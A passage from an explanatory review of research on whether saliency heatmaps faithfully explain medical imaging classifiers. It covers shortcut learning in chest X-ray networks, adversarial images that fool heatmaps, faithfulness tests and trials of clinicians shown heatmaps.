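If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heatmap's total, E is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image corrects for differences in how hospitals frame it. The measure is crude, since a heatmap centred on the wrong lung scores as high as one centred on the tumour, but a low score could reveal that a model relies on a tag in the corner.

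They then measured how well enrichment separates correct flags from false alarms, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher value than a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. They compared enrichment with the model's confidence, measured by how far its output exceeds the cut-off. The last column of the table shows the result of adding enrichment to an error detector that already used confidence and the agreement between the model's outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image. They had calibrated this detector on NIH patients.

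| Model and site | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | +0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

Enrichment helped very little at best, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, it made the detector worse. Among NIH flags of similar confidence, those with heatmaps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector counted concentration as weak evidence of an error. In Hanoi, such flags were more likely to be right, but the detector still counted concentration against them. The same reversal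 appeared with two other attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, so it wasn't specific to Grad-CAM.

The reversal probably stems largely from which findings were common at each hospital. Within single findings, enrichment was little better than chance at both sites, with a median AUC of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Heatmaps for enlarged hearts are among the most concentrated on the chest, and enlarged hearts made up about 15% of DenseNet-121's flags in Hanoi but only 3% at NIH. If most of those Hanoi flags were correct, concentration would look like a sign of correctness there, even though it doesn't show whether any one patient's heart is enlarged.

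Recalibrating the detector on Hanoi patients corrected the direction, but the gain for flags was only 0.009, with a confidence interval that included zero. Local calibration did help detect missed findings, raising the AUC by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four cases outside NIH. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated heatmaps than findings that were truly absent, apparently because the model had detected something but not enough to raise a flag. A hospital would need its own labelled X-rays to exploit this, and Chapagai and colleagues think it would do better to use those X-rays to reset the cut-offs.

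Confidence also gives only limited protection against false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half of DenseNet-121's flags in Hanoi lowered the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3% in Hanoi and raised it slightly at NIH, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

These results concern a single number that summarizes each heatmap. A radiologist might notice something in the heatmap that the number misses, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test this. They did find that heatmaps for wrong flags were usually as anatomically plausible as those for correct flags, which would make it difficult for a radiologist to spot the wrong ones from the heatmap.

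### How the heatmap repeats the class score

For DenseNet-121, part of the explanation is algebraic. In the earlier example with two feature maps, the cells of the weighted sum averaged to the class score. The same holds, apart from a constant b, for any network that averages its feature maps in the last step. If each feature map Aₖ has Z cells and a learned weight wₖ, the class score is

y = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

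Raising any one cell of Aₖ by a small amount raises y by wₖ/Z times that amount, wherever the cell is. The gradient is the same across the whole feature map, so its average, Grad-CAM's weight αₖ, is also wₖ/Z. The factor 1/Z dims every cell equally and can be left out. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, its heatmap is then

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j)

This is the class activation map. Adding up all its cells, and changing the order of the two sums, gives

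Σᵢⱼ M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = Z(y − b)

The right-hand side is the class score y, apart from two constants. For the DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues trained, the map is a 10×10 grid whose values sum to 100 × (y − b). If the model is confidently wrong, y is high, and the map must contain strong positive evidence somewhere.

The identity fixes the heatmap's total but not its arrangement. Enrichment depends only on the arrangement, and for flagged findings it was almost uncorrelated with confidence, so it could have added information. It added little because the evidence behind a false alarm usually lies in the chest too. ViT-B/16 has no averaging step of this kind, and its heatmaps were no better at revealing errors, so the identity can't be the whole explanation.

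### A changed diagnosis with the same heatmap

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm to search for tiny changes to the pixels of chest X-rays that would reverse a network's diagnosis but preserve its heatmap. On two networks the researchers had trained, the AUC for detecting disease fell from 0.88 to 0.05 or less. The heatmaps from before and after the changes had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of at least 0.76 for all seven saliency methods tested. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, fell from 67.1% to 2% while the highlighted region stayed much the same.

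This can be consistent with the identity above. The total of a class activation map has to fall when the class score does, but programs commonly rescale each heatmap to its own range before displaying it, so a map with a much smaller total can look the same.

The researchers also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor. They had no access to its design or weights, so they made the altered X-rays using three of their own networks as stand-ins. The prototype's AUC fell by 8.6% on average over four findings, and the SSIM between its heatmaps stayed above 0.88. This is weaker evidence than the results on their own networks, because a drop of 8.6% leaves many predictions nearly unchanged, and the heatmaps for those predictions would be expected to change little.

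With different alterations, Zhang and colleagues also pulled the heatmaps towards a square in the top right corner of the image, while the AUC of both their networks stayed at 0.88. Grad-CAM's heatmaps resembled the target square least, with an SSIM of 0.65, against 0.74 to 0.94 for the other methods.

Two radiologists then tried to pick out the altered X-ray in 270 pairs and were right 23% and 45% of the time. The paper presents this as proof that the changes are hard to see. But guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so the radiologist who scored 23% may have noticed a difference and mistaken the altered image for the original.

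Ordinary X-rays don't contain changes designed to fool a network, so the experiment can't show how often a diagnosis would change in a hospital while its heatmap stayed the same. But it does show that an unchanged heatmap doesn't prove the diagnosis is unchanged.

### Better overlap without better faithfulness

A heatmap can match the radiologists better while describing the model less well, so overlap with the disease does not measure faithfulness. Qiu built such a heatmap with a method called PACE, which multiplies the class activation map by a second map showing how unusual each part of an X-ray is compared with the same part of 1,000 others. The second map comes from a separate network trained without disease labels, and the classifier doesn't use it. With DenseNet-121, PACE beat its moved boxes on five or six of the seven findings.

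To test faithfulness, Qiu covered each square of a 16×16 grid with the image's average brightness, recorded how much the class score changed, and correlated these changes with the heatmap. The correlation was 0.223 for the class activation map, 0.205 for Grad-CAM and 0.154 for PACE. PACE lost its advantage in localization when the boxes were drawn in other ways, but it was the least faithful of the three methods on all three networks tested.

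Even 0.223 is low for a map whose cells add up exactly to the class score. A likely reason is that each cell of the last feature map depends on a wide area of the X-ray, so covering one square also changes cells some distance away. The decomposition is exact for the network's last layer, but a doctor takes the heatmap to show how much the pixels under each cell contributed to the score.

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from changing how networks are trained. The networks distinguished three types of brain tumour on MRI scans. Some were also trained so that the heatmap of a cropped or flipped scan would match the original heatmap, cropped or flipped in the same way. In these networks, the heatmap's brightest point fell on the tumour in 36.0% of scans, up from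 27.2% without the extra training goal, and the share of the heatmap inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%.

Three measures of faithfulness gave different results on whether the heatmaps had improved. In a deletion test, which works like the patch-covering test by Binder and colleagues, the heatmaps got worse, from 0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better. In an insertion test, which instead restores the pixels starting with the most highlighted, they improved from 0.73 to 0.78. A test that removes whole regions gave 0.57 both times. Both changes are about as small as the variation between the five splits of the data, so there is no good evidence that the heatmaps got better or worse.

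A faithful heatmap for this dataset might not highlight the tumour. Earlier research had shown that a model can predict the tumour type from other cues, such as the surrounding anatomy and which slice of the scan was chosen. For pituitary tumours, both kinds of network were right in more than 94% of cases, but the heatmap's brightest point fell on the tumour in less than 13%. If the networks were using the surroundings, the heatmaps that missed the tumour correctly showed what the networks relied on.

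### Faults in the deletion test

A deletion test has to replace the pixels it removes with something, and the choice can determine the result. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four options on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. Three fill the deleted patches with an extreme black, an extreme white, or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the patches out of the transformer's calculation. As a baseline, they also deleted patches in random order. The table gives the area under the curve of the model's confidence as patches disappear, so lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and HiResCAM are two other heatmap methods.

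| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM barely beats random order and HiResCAM does slightly worse. A researcher who used only black patches would conclude that the heatmaps contain almost no information about the model. With attention masking, both methods do far better than random order. The black patches were darker than anything in the test scans, so they probably disrupted the model's prediction wherever they appeared.

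Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods depends on the replacement. Their table supports this only in part, since Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the top two places in every column and the differences between them are well within the confidence intervals. The change relative to random order is much larger, and it is visible only because the table includes a row for random order. The model was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the numbers may differ for a more accurate one.

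*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* uses a gentler replacement, filling the deleted pixels of a mammogram with values interpolated from their neighbours. In 94% to 99% of the 1,345 views of malignant breasts, deleting the most highlighted pixels first lowered the cancer score more than deleting the least highlighted first. That test is lenient, however, and the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the cancer in only 58% of views of non-dense breasts and 44% of views of dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour.

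Differences in the type of cancer explain about half of that gap. Calcifications, tiny specks of calcium that heatmaps locate poorly, made up 59% of the cancers in dense breasts and 32% in other breasts. The study also measured directly whether the classifiers used the cancer. It compared the drop in the score when the cancer was filled in from the surrounding tissue with the drop when areas of the same shape elsewhere were filled in. The classifiers relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, and some of this difference remained after adjusting for the type of lesion. Heatmaps from networks with random weights showed no gap between dense and other breasts. At least some of the misses in dense breasts therefore seem to come from the classifiers, which Saporta and colleagues could not distinguish from a faulty heatmap.

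## What heatmaps revealed and missed when models used shortcuts

A heatmap that highlights something other than the disease may accurately show what the model used. Two well-known studies found that chest X-ray networks were using shortcuts, and heatmaps helped identify which cues the networks could have picked up. But in both cases the researchers already had reason to be suspicious, because the networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. In later experiments, researchers planted shortcuts to test whether heatmaps would reveal a problem to someone who suspected nothing.

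### The hospital as a clue to pneumonia

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from these two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

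Even the higher score was suspicious, since the same network reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. AUC measures how often a network ranks a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it. In roughly 73% of these pairs in the combined test set, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from NIH, so a network could rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

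To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied how common pneumonia was in each half. When it was equally common in both, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the same two sources and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had it, the score rose to 0.899 on the same two sources and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

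None of this evidence came from heatmaps. The researchers made heatmaps for a separate network, which they had trained to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. That network was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. The heatmaps therefore identified one clue that a pneumonia network could use, but did not show that the pneumonia network had used it.

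The model didn't need the token to identify an NIH X-ray. The maps divided each X-ray into 49 regions, and in a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. This may exaggerate how widespread the clues were, because each region of the last layer draws on a wide area of the image. Because so many regions contributed, the researchers had to subtract the average from each map to make the token stand out.

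A network could tell portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards with 100% accuracy. Researchers found another clue to the department only by looking through the X-rays themselves. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive kept the emergency X-rays in inverted colours, with air in white. A heatmap is poorly suited to showing this difference because inversion changes the whole image.

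### Markers and borders as clues to COVID-19

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Most had taken their positive and negative examples from different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks. They used 408 positive X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and negative X-rays from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

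The researchers then looked for the cause by applying expected gradients to the COVID-19 networks themselves. This method is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted left and right markers, arrows drawn on the figures, the edges of the image, or the patient's shoulders. The heatmaps gave the researchers specific suspicions to test.

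Swapping the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray raised the log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered them by 5.63 for the positive one. No more than about four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive ones, raised the log odds by 6.57.

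DeGrave and colleagues also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they often changed the markers and the brightness of the borders too. Because the generators learn whatever separates the two sets of images, they can expose differences that nobody has suggested. The altered images alone don't show which differences a classifier uses, so the researchers gave them to their classifiers, which reliably switched to the opposite diagnosis.

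They argue that testing at another hospital is not enough, because some shortcuts work there too. In both of their datasets, for example, the position of patients differed between positive and negative X-rays in the same way. A network that relied on position would stay accurate at the new hospital, so the test would not reveal the shortcut. Heatmaps could be valuable in such a case if they can expose a shortcut even when accuracy has not dropped.

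### A shortcut planted on purpose

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for diagnosing knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-rays. To study this situation, they planted shortcuts in training images and checked whether explanations exposed them. Other researchers have since done the same with text classifiers and language models.

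One task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. In one version, the researchers added the tag "MGH" to the training images of one group, children before puberty. In others, they added stripes or blurred the background. They repeated the experiments on knee X-rays and on photographs of ten dog breeds.

To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they calculated a spurious score:

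S = P(f(x with the tag) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j)

Here f(x) is the network's answer for image x, and j is the group whose training images had the tag. If a network places 200 untagged X-rays outside the pre-puberty group, and adding the tag moves 180 of them into it, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and group.

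They then compared heatmaps using structural similarity (SSIM), in three situations:

- **Known shortcut.** They compared the faulty network's heatmap for a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high score is good.
- **Unknown shortcut.** They compared the heatmaps of the faulty and normal networks for an image without the tag, since someone who doesn't know about the tag may never look at a tagged image. A high score is bad, because the faulty network then looks normal.
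- **False alarm.** They compared the two networks' heatmaps for a tagged image, and also compared the normal network's heatmap with the ideal map. High scores are bad, because the normal network then appears to use the tag.

The table gives the average scores for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Method | Known shortcut | Unknown shortcut | False alarm: normal vs faulty network | False alarm: normal network vs ideal map |
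|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

All four methods marked the tag when it was in the image and the network used it. Guided backpropagation did this best, but it also had the worst scores in the other columns. Its resemblance to an edge detector would explain both results, since a printed tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it. None of the methods could show the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it, with scores between 0.13 and 0.21 for the known blur.

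The scores for unknown shortcuts are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert a user, but on their own scale, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means only weak similarity. By that standard, three of the four methods produced different maps for the faulty network. The difference may still be useless as a warning, because maps from ordinary networks also differ. In the chest X-ray tests by Arun and colleagues, SmoothGrad maps from two properly trained networks of the same design were no more alike than those from the faulty and normal networks. A user would also normally have only one network and no normal copy for comparison.

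### Tags highlighted in networks that ignore them

The false alarms are a more serious problem for anyone using heatmaps to confirm a suspicion. With plain gradients, the normal network's maps of hand X-rays matched the ideal tag map almost as well as the faulty network's, at 0.56 against 0.65. For dog breeds, the normal network's maps were the better match, at 0.76 against 0.71. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a network that ignored the tag.

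*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with a larger experiment. It was inspired by a famous success from 2019, when heatmaps of a network that recognised horses highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in the horse pictures. Clark and colleagues added a faint watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. For some networks, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the training data had the watermark, so it helped to predict the label. For others, half of each had it, or none did. The networks trained with the predictive watermark clearly relied on it, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer predicted the label.

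The heatmaps hardly reflected whether the watermark had been useful in training. Under all five attribution methods tested, pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the importance of the average pixel in either case. The difference between training on images where the watermark was useful and training on images where it appeared equally often on cats and dogs explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in the area's importance. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 61% to 70%. The watermark got the most importance in networks trained only on images without watermarks.

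Brightness seems to account for much of this. When the researchers reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had high values, three of the methods mostly gave the watermarked area less importance than they gave the same area without a watermark. One of them was integrated gradients, whose maps partly reproduce the input image.

The experiment did not include Grad-CAM or medical images, and it ignored the signs of the pixel scores, which had made a large difference in the randomization tests. But the left and right markers on X-rays are also bright and sharp-edged, so a heatmap might highlight them in any network. The evidence that the COVID-19 networks used the markers is therefore much stronger from DeGrave and colleagues' marker swaps than from their heatmaps.

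### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge networks using explanations. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The participants were not clinicians, and the network they judged classified dog breeds, so the results may not carry over to radiologists. The researchers warned some participants, but not others, about possible shortcuts.

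One of the explanation methods was TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). A user collects images that share a concept, such as a hospital tag, and other images for comparison. A simple classifier learns to separate the network's activations for the two sets, which gives a direction for the concept. TCAV then measures how much the score for a class would change if an image's activation moved slightly in that direction.

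Other participants saw either SmoothGrad heatmaps or the training images that most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. Participants rated whether they would recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
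| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only TCAV led participants to reject the faulty network, and only when they had been warned. Without a warning, the explanations still lowered the faulty network's median rating from 4 to 3, which with SmoothGrad and TCAV was one point below the normal network's rating. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, participants had become less confident in the network but had not decided against it. A hospital might still adopt the network after such a rating.

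TCAV's advantage depends on the user choosing the right concept. When the researchers tested the hand X-ray networks for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected all but the blur and raised no false alarm for the normal network. When they tested only parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between the faulty and normal networks. They also tried ACE, which uses segments of the images as concepts, so nobody has to think of the tag in advance. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

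### A trained classifier in place of a person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about heatmaps the same year, in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). They replaced the human reader with a classifier that learned to tell the explanations of faulty networks from those of normal ones. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier on the explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on those from the remaining 30. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means that the explanations gave it no usable information.

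With integrated gradients, the classifier scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of shapes, depending on the shortcut, and between 0.99 and 1.00 on the other. On the second set, it scored at least 0.98 even for images that lacked the shortcut and belonged to a class unrelated to it. A person looking at those heatmaps would see nothing obviously wrong. The classifier scored between 0.68 and 0.89 with influential training images, and between 0.57 and 0.74 with a concept method called CME. The study did not test TCAV.

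These results are compatible with the failures of human readers, because a heatmap can contain information that people can't see. But the classifier had been trained on examples from dozens of networks with the same shortcut it was tested on, so the shortcut was unknown only in that nobody had described it. Someone checking a hospital's network has no such set of examples. The classifier's near-perfect scores could also come from detecting some other side effect of training on altered images, rather than the shortcut itself.

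Cardozo and colleagues convincingly criticize the SSIM measures. In a simple task, they compared ideal heatmaps, which marked exactly what each network used, with heatmaps of pure noise. For known shortcuts, noise scored 0.965 and the ideal maps 1.000. For unknown shortcuts, noise scored 0.996 and the ideal maps 0.991. Their classifier separated the two clearly, with accuracies of 0.512 for noise and 0.823 for the ideal maps. We therefore can't tell how good or bad the SSIM scores for the hand X-rays are without comparing them with scores for random heatmaps.

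### Medical tests since 2025

Recent medical studies have found heatmaps most useful for shortcuts that a doctor can recognise. In *Mask of Truth*, heatmaps made with SHAP showed a network using pacemakers as evidence of an enlarged heart. A pacemaker doesn't enlarge the heart, but the two often occur together, so the map made sense to a reader. When the researchers removed the relevant anatomy from the X-rays, the maps highlighted places at the edge of the image for no apparent reason. *Mask of Truth* adds that explanations of single images may miss shortcuts that affect the whole image, such as noise from a particular scanner.

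Combining the heatmaps of many patients can help detect clues that are invisible in any single one. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks used signs of a patient's sex to diagnose Alzheimer's disease or fluid around the lung. They divided each image into regions, ranked the regions by average attribution, and took each region's median rank over all patients. They did this for the network under test, one trained to predict sex, and one trained on data in which sex did not predict the diagnosis. If the rankings for the network under test are similar to those for the sex network, the two may be using the same clues.

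The measures responded to how strongly sex predicted the diagnosis in the training data. The comparison also partly addresses the problem Clark and colleagues found, since a bright marker should affect the maps of all three networks. It works without anyone knowing what the clue looks like, but someone must first suspect that the networks use sex and have a record of it for each patient. An older method, SpRAy, doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular clue first. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how it sorts many heatmaps into clusters that may correspond to different strategies. A person still has to work out what each cluster means, which is difficult if the clue isn't visible.

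In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on edited images rather than heatmaps. Their program adds a disease to a real chest X-ray and leaves the rest of the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. Radiologists judged about 93% of the edited X-rays realistic. The researchers ran four existing models on X-rays before and after the edit. Adding one disease raised the models' predictions for others. For example, adding a lung mass raised one model's predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers used heatmaps only as a follow-up, and these showed that one of the models focused on the added disease when it predicted a different one.

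Some of these increases may have been correct, because the edits sometimes changed more than the intended disease. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the X-rays edited to show most other diseases, and in 92% of those edited to show fluid in the lungs. Retraining gave stronger evidence. A network trained on both real and edited X-rays relied less on unrelated diseases, and on X-rays from a Spanish hospital it did better than a comparable network for five of six findings. But the retrained network also tended to miss a disease when another was present, probably because each edit had added only one. With this method, researchers don't have to guess which diseases a model confuses, but they can test only the changes they think to make.

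## What happened when clinicians were shown heatmaps

A heatmap that exposes a shortcut protects a patient only if the clinician notices the problem and rejects the model's answer. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong, makes this less likely. A randomized trial published in 2023 tested whether heatmaps could counter this bias and found no clear benefit. The strongest result in favour of heatmaps came a year later, in a study where radiologists read X-rays more accurately with them. But the radiologists improved by following correct advice more often, and there was no sign that they caught more of the model's mistakes.

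### A trial with deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and other researchers recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They judged why patients were in acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath, by rating the likelihood of three causes for each patient: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

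Each participant received up to nine case descriptions with the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Two came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy. Six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The remaining case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to the medical news site MDedge. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

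The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. Each participant saw one of them. The first always rated heart failure as likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The second did the same for pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and the third for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Predictions for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model.

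The heatmaps were Grad-CAM maps laid over the X-ray. Participants saw one only when the model scored a diagnosis above 50 out of 100, according to a copy of the registration on BiotechHunter. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces two of them. The standard model's map for a patient with pneumonia highlighted a relevant part of the lung. The age-biased model's map highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density indicates old age. The researchers had made this second map with a network trained to predict age, then presented it to clinicians as an explanation of the model's pneumonia score.

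This test of heatmaps was easier than real use, at least for the age bias, because a real model would probably combine age with signs of pneumonia, and its heatmap would mark some of both. The filter was harder to detect, because it presumably altered the whole X-ray, and heatmaps show such changes poorly.

Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

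| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, participants who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (the rounded figures in the table give 2.2). The confidence interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Because it includes zero, the trial does not show that heatmaps helped. The interval is also consistent with heatmaps recovering up to 7.2 points, nearly two-thirds of the 11.3 points lost to the bias, but not with a full recovery.

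The width of the interval also implies a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. A true benefit of 3 points, which a hospital might well value, would reach statistical significance only about one time in five. The benefit would have to be about 7 points to reach significance four times in five.

If clinicians had been using the heatmaps to recognise bias, the heatmaps should have helped much more with the biased models than with the standard one. But the gains were similar, at 2.3 points for the biased models and 1.5 for the standard model. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heatmap and what it means. They can easily see that a heatmap highlights a collar bone rather than a lung, but they must also infer that the model's high pneumonia score reflects the patient's old age and is therefore worthless.

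The trial matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. An alternative is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and no heatmaps. When the model was wrong, seeing its prediction cut the share of correct treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. A message that the model "defers to you" recovered part of the loss, but clinicians then more often failed to treat a condition the patient had. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, which a hospital would not have in advance, so a real system would probably do worse.

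### Radiologists who did better with heatmaps

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one. All of them saw a score from the same model, and a randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps. Radiologists with heatmaps reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, against 79.1% for the others, a difference of 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Balanced accuracy averages the share of lesions found and the share of clear X-rays judged clear.

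Radiologists with and without heatmaps found the same share of lesions, 90.4%, so the whole gain came from X-rays without lesions. The averages imply that radiologists with heatmaps correctly cleared about 77% of those X-rays, and radiologists without them about 68%. Each radiologist with heatmaps therefore raised roughly 10 false alarms instead of 14. Fewer false alarms would spare patients unnecessary CT scans, but that is a different benefit from catching a model's errors.

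The two trials disagree less than they appear to. With a sound model, adding heatmaps improved performance by 1.5 points in the Michigan trial and by 4.7 points among the radiologists, and the smaller figure lies within the confidence interval of the larger. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the biased explanations in the Michigan trial made heatmaps less useful by reducing participants' trust in the AI. That is possible, but if the heatmaps had made participants suspicious, they should have rejected more of the biased predictions, and there was little sign that they did.

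The tasks also differed. A lung lesion is often small and easy to miss, so a map marking a possible lesion gives a radiologist a specific place to check. Identifying the cause of respiratory failure requires the patient's history and laboratory results as well as the X-ray, so a highlighted area helps much less. The participants in Michigan were also not specialists in reading X-rays.

The quality of the model probably mattered too. In the radiologists' experiment, the model's scores imply that it was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, so anything that made people follow it more often was likely to raise their accuracy. Without heatmaps, the radiologists did worse than the model alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%. The quality of the heatmaps is harder to judge. Senoner and colleagues found that two other algorithms produced similar maps, but agreement between algorithms does not establish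 that any is faithful.

### Correct advice and wrong advice

An explanation can raise clinicians' accuracy just by making them agree with the model more often. To protect patients, it has to make clinicians agree more when the model is right and less when it is wrong. Average accuracy can't distinguish these effects, so studies need to report results separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong.

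Senoner and colleagues did so for the radiologists and for 48 Siemens factory workers who inspected pictures of circuit boards. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the same breakdown for explanations in words. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for people without explanations and the second is for people with them.

| Experiment | Followed correct advice | Overruled wrong advice |
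|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, heatmaps | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Radiologists, heatmaps | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Explanations in words | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |

Only the factory workers improved in both columns. Their heatmaps marked where a board differed from one without defects, and a worker can usually see whether a component is missing. A radiologist looking at a highlighted shadow on an X-ray may still not know whether it is a lesion.

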